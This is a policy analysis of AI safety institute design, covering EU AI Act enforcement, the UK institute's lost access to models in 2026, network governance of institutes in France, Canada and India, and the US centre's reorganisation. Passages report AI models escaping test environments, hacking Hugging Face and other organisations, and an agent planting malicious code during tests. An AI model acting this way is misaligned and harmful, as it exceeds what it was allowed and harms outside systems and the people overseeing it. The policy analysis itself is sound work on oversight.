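The AI Office still prefers to work through discussion with developers. Since 2025 it has held technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

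The first reported use of those powers came about a month after they took effect. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said some developers had received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers can thus avoid formal demands by cooperating early, so voluntary cooperation still plays a part when a regulator has legal powers.

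Two incidents gave the AI Office its first difficult case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On the record, Virkkunen said only that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

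By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had "sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model.

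The case may also expose a gap in the Act, which exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts doubt that the Act covers it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the legal experts are right, the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market but weak ones during testing, when developers first discover what a model can do. Anyone drafting a similar law should specify whether it covers internal testing.

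Staff numbers also limit the EU's AI Office. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported a reply from Virkkunen that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The UK institute, which has no powers, already had more than twice as many full-time staff in mid-2025. Outside experts can partly make up the difference, but the office's own staff still have to choose them, check their work and defend the results against a company's lawyers.

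### The case for and against separation

The main argument for keeping testers apart from regulators is that developers will show more to a body that cannot punish them. An engineer can tell a tester informally where a model's safeguards are weak. The same remark made to a regulator may become evidence, so the company's lawyers will want to approve it first. They have reason to be cautious under the EU's rules, because an incomplete answer to a formal demand can lead to a fine. And if the Commission uses documents volunteered by one company in a case against another, the second company's outside lawyers and experts may get to see them.

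Several facts fit this argument. The UK institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through voluntary testing, so developers must have given it models worth testing. Anthropic offered the EU's cyber security agency access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. That agency advises and supports the Commission but does not decide on fines under the AI Act. The AI Office, by contrast, was not satisfied with the papers that Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered.

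None of this proves that these bodies got access because they lack legal powers. The UK institute started earlier than the AI Office and has more safety staff, and a cyber security agency is an obvious partner for a developer whose model finds security flaws. The American case is also evidence against that explanation. In 2026 US officials saw new models before the UK institute did, even though the US government had temporarily banned exports of two Anthropic models in June. The US centre has no legal powers of its own, but it belongs to a government that can do developers great harm. Companies seem to share a lot with a government if they trust it or if refusing it would be too risky.

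Critics of separation reply that a finding is of little use if nobody has to act on it. For example, the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that figure does not show how many of them companies fixed. A developer under pressure to release can accept a report, fix the easy parts and postpone the rest. But the critics also have little evidence, because the EU's powers are only four months old and it has not yet shown that a regulator with a laboratory gets flaws fixed faster.

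A tester that depends on goodwill may also soften its criticism. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) is evidence against this, because it reports critical findings about a model from a company whose cooperation the UK institute needs. But publications cannot rule out subtler caution, such as a milder summary or a decision not to run a test.

Another argument for keeping a safety laboratory close to the regulator is that nobody yet knows how to regulate advanced AI well, so rules will have to change as research advances. A regulator that waits for an outside laboratory's reports will always be a little behind. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes a proposal, based on this reasoning, for a British national laboratory called Sentinel, which would be the "brain" of a national and an international regulator. The proposal does not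 require a single organisation, because a separate laboratory could fill this role if it exchanged staff and results with the regulator every week.

The evidence so far does not justify merging testing and regulation everywhere, or keeping them strictly apart. A country that already has an AI law and a capable regulator could reasonably keep its testers in a separate unit, if the regulator has to respond to their findings. A country without such a law has no regulator to connect its testers to, so in practice it must choose between voluntary access and new legislation. The British experience of 2026 is the best test of how useful voluntary access is.

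### How the UK institute lost access in 2026

Until September 2026, leading developers let the UK institute test their new models before release, although no law required it. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, and gave access only to approved partners, which did not include the UK institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

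The timing of the exclusion invited suspicion because the agent that had tried to plant malicious code during the institute's tests in July ran on an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or linked it to the July findings. The institute tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, in the same week as the Mythos launch, so British testers had not lost access to American models in general.

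On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, adding, "Because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

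On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the institute early access without conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the actual interruption was probably longer. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report of the reversal.

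Anthropic announced that access to Mythos 5.1 was restricted to US organisations, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged on the record that the institute did not have the model. Only unnamed people have described the White House request. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Politico's sources as one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The report is very likely true, because people in two governments with different interests gave the same account.

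Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, but Anthropic declined to comment, so nobody has confirmed that the request was the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear whether the institute missed the models released on 22 September. Kelly asked both companies while reporting *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), but neither had answered by publication. The account of the reversal comes from the Telegraph, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

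The stated reason is partly plausible. The US government has an interest in repairing American systems before more people can use a model that is good at finding their security flaws. But the British testers would have been looking for the same kinds of flaws and could have helped with the repairs. The official also said that US review came first for every new frontier model. If so, the institute could have tested Astra in early September only after the Americans had finished. In June 2024, under the previous administration, the British had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the Americans did.

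### What a British law could have changed

A law giving the UK institute a right to new models would have helped most against a request that developers were free to refuse. If Parliament had required developers to submit a new model to the institute before offering it to British customers, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that agreeing to its request would delay their British launches or break British law. Without such a law, agreeing had few consequences for them.

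Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer that model to British customers. The EU's powers are similarly limited to companies that offer a model in the EU. Parliament could extend the duty to any developer that does business in Britain. A court could then fine the developer's British subsidiary, but it could not retrieve model weights from a US data centre. Early testing in Britain also would not stop a criminal from using a model released only in the US to attack a British hospital.

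No British law could have overridden an American order. In June the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Under such an order, a developer that obeyed a British demand for the model would break American law. It would probably keep the model out of Britain instead, leaving the country unable to test or use it.

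If a company expects an order to follow a refusal, it may also treat a government request as an order, regardless of British law. In July, CNBC's sources said the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a decision the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

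The proposals that reached Parliament in 2026 address only part of this. The government's October clause on inspecting AI companies and testing their products would fill the gap in British powers, but it would not settle a conflict with the US. A separate bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, which Jones also describes, would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain and would have the government watch for and limit systems that might lead to it. The bill mainly covers what companies build in Britain, so it would have done little for access to a model built abroad.

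The Telegraph reports that a decision in Washington ended the interruption, without any new UK law. For a country in Britain's position, the most useful addition to a law would be an agreement with the developers' home government on the order and timing of tests. For example, the US might test first, and the British testers would follow within a fixed number of days. This would address the security concern the American official cited, and any longer delay would clearly breach the agreement. The agreement would still depend on the US government keeping its word, so it would be a weaker guarantee than a legal right to access the model, but a more realistic one.

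### From a finding to a fix

Whichever design a government chooses, it should write down before the first test what happens if a test goes badly. After a serious finding, everyone involved has a reason to delay. The developer wants to release its model, the ministry may fear for an investment, and a security agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret. The EU has written down much of its process, in which a finding can lead to dialogue, then to binding commitments, then to a request that the developer take measures, and finally to a fine. Under the UK design, the institute can only inform the company and ministers and try to persuade them to act.

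The table proposes a route for three kinds of finding. It is a suggestion, and does not describe any existing institute's rules.

| Finding | Who is told first | Who can order a fix | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can get round the safeguards of a released model | The developer's security team and the national cyber agency | The regulator; if there is none, a minister asks in writing and the developer must reply | After the fix, or on a date fixed in advance |
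| An unreleased model has a dangerous capability | The developer, the responsible minister and the security agencies | The regulator, if it can block a release; otherwise the developer decides and the institute records its advice | At release, in a summary without dangerous details |
| A model under test acts against outsiders | The owners of the affected systems, the developer and the cyber agency | The head of the institute, who stops the test | Within days, once the owners can protect themselves |

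The column on orders needs the most care, because in many countries nobody has the power to order a developer to act. In those countries, the founding document should state this and name the person who takes over when a developer refuses. For the UK institute, that might be a Cabinet Office minister. Where a regulator does have the power, it should have to reply to the institute's findings in writing by a deadline, saying what it will do, if anything, and why.

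Developers should also report security incidents to the institute. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report such incidents when they involve their models. An institute that receives these reports can learn that something has gone wrong without early access to the model, and can test other companies' models for the same fault. The rules should name the foreign partners who receive a warning and specify which details they may see.

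The publication date should not depend on the consent of the developer or a minister. Both will sometimes have good reasons for delay, such as an unfinished repair, so the rules can allow one extension of fixed length, with the reason recorded. Without a default date, a ministry can stop publication by not deciding. The pause that US officials reportedly imposed on their centre's evaluation reports in June 2026 shows how easily this can happen without such a rule.

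An institute without legal powers can regularly publish a list of the frontier models it has and has not tested before release, with any reason the developer gave for a missing test. This would have been useful in September 2026, when the Financial Times first reported that Mythos 5.1 had not gone to the institute. The list would not reveal a model's weaknesses. It would show hospitals, banks and other customers which new products had been released without a government test, and a developer that wanted their business would have to explain why.

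## One organisation or a network of existing ones

Every institute needs someone to employ the testers, sign agreements with developers, handle secret material and publish results. In a network, several organisations may share these tasks, so the government has to settle who does what and how the members make joint decisions. Researchers were studying how networks make decisions long before the first AI safety institute was set up.

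### Three ways to govern a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network as three or more legally independent organisations that work towards a common goal as well as their own goals. Many of its examples come from health care, social services and business.

Under shared governance, the members make all the decisions together, either in regular meetings or informally. In a network with a lead organisation, one member coordinates the work and makes the main decisions, as a hospital might for the clinics around it. The members can also have a separate administrative office run the network, which provides no services of its own. This office may be a single person, or it may have a director, staff and a board drawn from the members.

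Provan and Kenis argue that the best form depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Administrative office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Most members trust each other | Members mainly trust the leader | Fairly widespread, and members monitor the office |
| Number of members | Few, probably fewer than six to eight | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
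| Need for common skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Shared governance needs trust across the whole network, so trust between a few pairs of members is not enough. A network run by a lead organisation needs less of this trust, because the lead deals with each member largely separately. Agreement on goals means agreement about what the network is for, and members can still have different aims of their own. Very similar organisations may cooperate badly because they compete.

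Common skills are those the whole network needs, such as raising money or settling disputes. For an AI safety institute, they would include negotiating access to models and running secure computers for tests. A university department or a standards laboratory may have nobody to spare for such work.

Each form has typical weaknesses. Shared governance involves everyone but takes time, and members may lose their early enthusiasm and leave most of the work to a few. A lead organisation is quicker and already has a reputation outside the network, but it may put its own needs first, and the other members may lose interest. An administrative office is a compromise between the two, though members may come to see it as bureaucracy.

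The paper proposes these relationships without testing them. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of later studies that cite it, found that researchers had widely adopted its vocabulary but that the theory still needed development and testing. The limit of six to eight members comes from research on small groups, so a designer should not treat it as a rule for ministries and laboratories. Provan and Kenis also do not say how to weigh the conditions when they conflict. For example, four state bodies may be few enough and trust each other enough to govern themselves, but have nobody who can negotiate with a frontier developer.

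A network under shared governance can later adopt either of the other forms, which leaves it more options than a network that has already adopted one of them. This is a reason to start with shared governance while the members are only doing research together. Once they test dangerous models, someone must be able to stop a test without waiting for the members to meet.

### Who does what in six institutes

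The table below applies four practical questions to six institutes. "Probably" marks an inference from an institute's structure.

| Institute | Who employs the testers? | Who signs with developers? | Who may see secret material? | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The institute, as part of the Cabinet Office | The institute | Probably the institute's cleared staff | The institute |
| France | Probably each of the four members | Unclear | Probably the defence secretariat and the cyber security agency | Unclear |
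| India | The partner organisations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Canada | The National Research Council, and research bodies with grants | The institute's office in the innovation ministry | Probably federal officials only | The ministry, the funding body and the researchers |
| Japan | Probably the host agency | Unclear | Unclear | The institute |
| South Korea | Probably the host research organisation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

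The unclear entries matter because a developer that wants to hand over an unreleased model needs to know who will sign for it and who will see it. A government should be able to answer both questions on the day it announces the institute.

The UK's AI Security Institute began as a directorate of the science ministry, meaning a division of it rather than a separate legal body. The institute says it has £66 million per financial year. Its policy and operations teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and describes itself as a unique structure within government that can "operate like a startup".

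The institute has close contact with people who handle secrets. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the 2025 announcement of its new name promised that it would work with the national security community. The institute can also publish unwelcome conclusions. On 30 November 2026 it posted its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website. The institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

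A prime minister can move a directorate easily. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office used one fact sheet to announce both the institute's transfer and the division of the science ministry's functions among other departments. Moving a network would mean changing agreements with each member, which makes a network slower to reorganise but gives its members some protection if a new government loses interest.

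France's INESIA has four members, which are ANSSI (cyber security), Inria (computer science), LNE (testing) and PEReN (digital regulation). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, under the prime minister's office, leads the institute alongside the Directorate General for Enterprise, according to InDiplomacy. The government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents the institute as a way to create trust in AI.

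INESIA does not fully match any of the three forms. The two bodies that lead it are outside the group of four members, as an administrative office would be, but they have many other duties. Shared governance might have been enough for research, since there are only four members, all of them public bodies. But the tests touch on national security, which is a good reason to have a body with experience of handling secrets lead the institute. Joint leadership is harder to justify, because a security secretariat and an enterprise directorate may disagree about whether to publish a flaw in a French company's model. INESIA needs a rule for who decides in such a case.

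**India.** The Indian institute comes closest to having an administrative office. According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, incubates the institute, and research bodies and private partners join the hub and take up projects. Each partner sets up a dedicated "cell" to do the work the institute allocates to it. IndiaAI says the institute will allocate this work partly according to the partner's expertise and the areas it has offered to support, and expects to change the allocation as needs change.

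The call for partners was open to universities, research organisations, government agencies, startups and other companies. Provan and Kenis would recommend a central office for a group this large and varied. But the hub will need enough technical staff of its own to judge the results of the tasks it hands out. It also needs strict rules on conflicts of interest, because a company with a cell could otherwise help to write a benchmark that suits its own products.

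**Canada.** The Canadian institute is closest to the lead-organisation form. An office in the federal innovation ministry coordinates policy and handles international engagement, and the research runs in two streams. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes the agreements behind them. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects the government has chosen, under a memorandum of understanding. CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects led by outside researchers, under a contribution agreement. The institute itself signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

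CIFAR's part of the network has an advisory council with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024). The council meets monthly by video and advises CIFAR on the programme, so the research institutes can influence decisions but cannot veto them.

Secrecy limits what members of the Canadian network can share with each other. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will share sensitive reports through appropriate channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. A university researcher with a CIFAR grant will not normally have access to these reports, so the ministry may know of a risk that it cannot explain to the people best able to study it. It could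 reduce the problem by giving a few researchers security clearance, or by turning secret findings into general research questions.

Several ministries help steer Japan's AI safety institute, but a single organisation, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, hosts it. The ministries can therefore share control without dividing the tests among their own laboratories, although disagreements between them can still delay the institute's work.

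South Korea placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public research organisation. Such a host can provide offices, engineers and administration from the start. But the institute has to follow the host's rules on pay and hiring, and it may have to test technology that the host helped to develop. In that case, the head of the institute should be able to publish the results without the host's approval.

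### The arithmetic of coordination

The number of working relationships grows quickly when every member of a network deals directly with every other. A network of n bodies has n(n − 1)/2 relationships, so eight bodies have 28. If the eight deal only with a separate hub, they need eight relationships, or seven if one of them acts as the hub.

| Members | Links if every pair deals directly | Links through a separate hub |
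|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 16 |

The number of possible relationships in a network grows quadratically with its membership, not "exponentially" as Provan and Kenis write. Doubling the membership from eight to 16 raises the number of links a little more than fourfold. The burden is still heavy, but it builds up gradually, so members have time to notice it and change the network's form.

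Coordinating through a separate hub takes as many links between organisations as direct contact does when there are three members, and only two fewer when there are four. A hub can even add links. If each of INESIA's four members dealt with both of the bodies that lead it, and those two dealt with each other, the network would need nine links, compared with six if the members dealt directly with one another. The case for the French arrangement therefore has to rest on its authority and its handling of secrets rather than on easier coordination.

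Canada's network avoids far more links between bodies. In 2025 CIFAR funded 12 projects. If each project counts as one body, then together with CIFAR, the National Research Council and the ministry's office there are 15. Linking every pair would take 105 agreements, while Canada's chain needs only 14. However, a researcher's warning has to pass through CIFAR before it reaches the ministry, and may lose detail or urgency on the way.

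The number of links doesn't show how much work each one takes. Two members that test the same model may need to talk every day, while two others may need only one email a year. A hub also has to pass messages between members. If all 28 pairs in a network of eight have something to discuss, the hub handles 28 conversations, whereas with direct links each member would handle only seven.

The hub is also a single point of failure. If eight bodies are linked directly and one closes, the other seven still have 21 links among them. If the eight are linked only through a separate hub and it closes, loses its budget or stops answering, they have no links left. A sensible compromise is to route most business through the hub but let members who often work together deal directly. Eight hub links and, for example, three direct ones make 11, still far fewer than the 28 needed to link every pair of members.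 The members should also agree in advance who takes over if the hub fails.

A single organisation avoids these links between members, but it still has to coordinate its own teams and maintain links with the cyber agency, regulators and universities. The fair comparison is therefore between coordinating teams under one head and coordinating partners that can refuse requests.

### What the designs have produced

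The UK institute moved quickly. Between October 2023 and early February 2024 it hired 23 researchers and began testing models before release, as the AI Security Institute reported at the time. It had a head start because it grew out of a taskforce set up in April 2023. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

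The AI Security Institute also does slower research. It found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Its study of how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal Science.

Canada's network has mostly produced research projects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects and involved more than 55 experts in its first year. One project assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. The National Research Council's stream had started another 13 projects, on topics such as deepfake detection and autonomous agents. In July 2025, the institute and its foreign partners also published a research agenda on AI-generated content.

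Canada's institute was slower to offer guidance under its own name. The Logic reported that when the institute launched in November 2024, officials had not yet decided whether to seek tests of models before release. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, is dated 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch. The post is on the institute's website, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes.

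Money explains part of the difference. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British budget. CIFAR received C$27 million of this. Only about 9% of CIFAR's share, C$2.4 million, was awarded in the first year, so most of the programme's research is still to come. After Davidson wrote in January 2026, CIFAR announced further awards of about C$1 million each in February and March.

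India was still building up its institute at the last official report, in March 2026, when the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that tools and frameworks were "being developed". IndiaAI had called for partners in May 2025 and extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Recruiting partners took time, which a government can save by naming existing agencies as members, as France did.

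France's results are harder to compare because INESIA's members also do their own work. If LNE evaluates a model, the result could count as LNE's, INESIA's or both. A network should label its joint work from the beginning so that ministers can judge it fairly.

These cases suggest that a single organisation is better at quickly testing unreleased models. But the British institute also had more money, an earlier start and strong political support, and any of these might have produced the same results with a different structure. The cases do show that starting with a network is not always faster.

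### What a network gains and loses

Apart from its effect on rule-making, the arguments for a network are a quick start, existing expertise and regional support. A government can announce a network without hiring anyone or passing a law, but this adds capacity only if the members already have relevant skills and free time.

France had good reason to use existing expertise. LNE (2025) says it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Such a laboratory knows how to design a repeatable test and report the uncertainty in its results. Testing whether an AI agent will break out of a secure computer requires other skills, so LNE's experience is useful for frontier testing but not sufficient. A new organisation would have had to hire specialists in both measurement and frontier testing, probably taking some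 from LNE.

Regional support matters most in federal or very large countries. Canada's national AI institutes are in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and the governments of Alberta and Québec already help fund CIFAR. If Ottawa had built one new laboratory, it would have had to choose a city and perhaps compete with the existing institutes for staff. India's partners can bring data and languages that a laboratory in Delhi would lack. But a government that chooses members to satisfy every region may find that few of them can test models.

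The most serious objection to networks is that nobody may be responsible. After a failed test, the laboratory can blame the instructions, the hub can blame the laboratory and the ministry can blame both. With one organisation, parliament knows whom to question, though it may not get an answer. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the UK institute's director on behalf of a House of Commons committee that the committee's request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In a network with four members and two leading bodies, it would have been less clear who was responsible for the delay.

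Networks can also do the same work twice. In Canada, the National Research Council has a project on deepfake detection, while CIFAR funds work on AI-generated content in the justice system. Both also support model evaluations. The projects on fake content may complement each other, since detecting a fake and deciding how a court should treat it are different problems. But if both teams collect similar fake videos or build similar tests, they waste money that a small institute cannot spare. Some repetition is useful when the second team checks an important result, so the members should decide in advance which tests to repeat.

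A network may also be weaker in negotiations with developers. Every extra organisation that handles an unreleased model could leak it, so a developer has reason to prefer one partner with one secure laboratory. If several members negotiate separately, the developer can choose the one that asks for least. Members may also have their own foreign partners. Inria, for example, agreed to work with the UK institute in February 2024, almost a year before France's institute, INESIA, existed. Such ties are valuable, but outsiders need to know whether Inria is speaking for itself or for INESIA.

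A single organisation has no guarantee of access either, as the UK institute found in September 2026. An institute's structure affects how easily a developer can cooperate, but a country's market, laws and alliances have more influence on whether the developer wants to. A network can remove much of its disadvantage by giving one member the right to negotiate for all.

Most of these failures give some warning.

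| Failure | Early signs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | Members refer the same question to each other; urgent findings wait for a joint meeting | Name one person who can stop a test and who answers to parliament |
| Duplicated work | Two members ask for the same model or build similar tests without knowing it | Keep a shared list of planned tests and check it before funding new ones |
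| Weak bargaining | Developers sign different terms with different members, or provide models only after release | Appoint one negotiator and use one standard agreement |
| Overloaded hub | Replies take longer each month; members start to go round the hub | Allow direct links between close partners and give the hub more staff |
| Tired members | The same few people attend meetings and do most of the work | Pay for members' time, or give one of them the lead |
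| Isolated single organisation | Its tests miss problems that universities, hospitals or regulators already know about | Exchange staff with them and fund outside research |

A government can use different structures for different tasks. Tests of unreleased models need secure computers, staff with security clearance and a clear chain of command, so one organisation should normally run them and deal with the developers. Research on released models can involve many universities, because a leak would do less harm and different approaches are useful. The UK institute already combines its own laboratory with grants to outside researchers. A country with a smaller budget could give the sensitive tests to its strongest existing laboratory and let a network do the rest. Germany, whose institute began as a virtual body made up of two agencies, could still do this by putting one agency in charge of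 all sensitive tests.

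## Funding, leadership and independence

An institute inside one ministry can act quickly, but its government can also change it quickly. The clearest case is the US centre, which got two new names, a new mission and three successive heads between June 2025 and November 2026. The administration also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, and none of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

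### From safety institute to CAISSI

The centre originated in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department placed it in NIST, the US standards agency. Biden avoided a long negotiation in Congress by using an executive order, but this also meant that the next president could change the institute without negotiating with Congress.

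In February 2025, weeks after President Trump returned to office, the institute did not take part in the AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement of the new name left most of the institute's tasks unchanged. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, without the word "safety".

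The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out the mission of the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks to national security. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors, follow international competition, and argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

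Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would keep testing but pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI. Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) called the renaming more than cosmetic. MacKenzie was right about the daily work, since the testing survived. But a body that concentrates on demonstrable risks has less reason to study dangers nobody has yet seen. In mid-2025, AI agents acting beyond their operators' control were largely a danger of this kind. The centre published guidance on the subject in October 2026, after several incidents had demonstrated the risk.

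The centre's leadership was less stable than its work. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said the appointment had been temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was running the centre alongside his main job.

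The centre paused its public reports in June, between the two departures, because officials told it to. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Wall Street Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked developers to hold new models back from the UK institute. The officials worried that advanced models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up the classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

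Members of both parties criticised the pause. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that the centre's reports helped outside researchers and had made American businesses aware of security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

The centre still publishes some work, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped altogether. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of several Chinese models released after the pause began. It also includes NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invites comments on draft guidance until February 2027. But none of the model assessments listed since the pause concerns an American model. According to an August letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026), the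 assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish such findings "as appropriate".

The centre also had little say in the temporary export ban on two Anthropic models in June. Transformer reports that its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before the ban, and that Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Good tests had little effect because nobody in the government was required to consider them.

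The centre's latest name probably has little to do with its work. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). He announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The mission on the centre's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

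### Closer to the White House

The informal reporting line became public on 8 November 2026, in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials described it on condition of anonymity, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. The events of 2026 support the critics, but they also show that the centre already had little independence. It answered only to the Commerce Department when the White House removed Burns and officials halted the reports, and the department did not protect it. The new arrangement may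 damage accountability more than independence. Commerce secretaries regularly have to answer questions from congressional committees, but White House advisers seldom testify, so it will be harder for Congress to learn who removed a finding.

Others think working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their best evidence is the export ban, because the people who settled it were close to the president and the centre's experts were not. The UK institute offers some support too. Transformer notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, that its work informs regulation, and that it has partners across government. The institute has moved to the Cabinet Office and still publishes unwelcome conclusions. But the British government announced that move openly, and the institute has a much larger budget than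 the US centre and more than three times its staff.

So far the evidence favours the critics. In November the centre still had no permanent director and no extra money, and there was no sign that its tests were changing decisions. The more hopeful view would be stronger if the White House delayed a release or demanded a fix because of something the centre found.

### Ten million dollars a year

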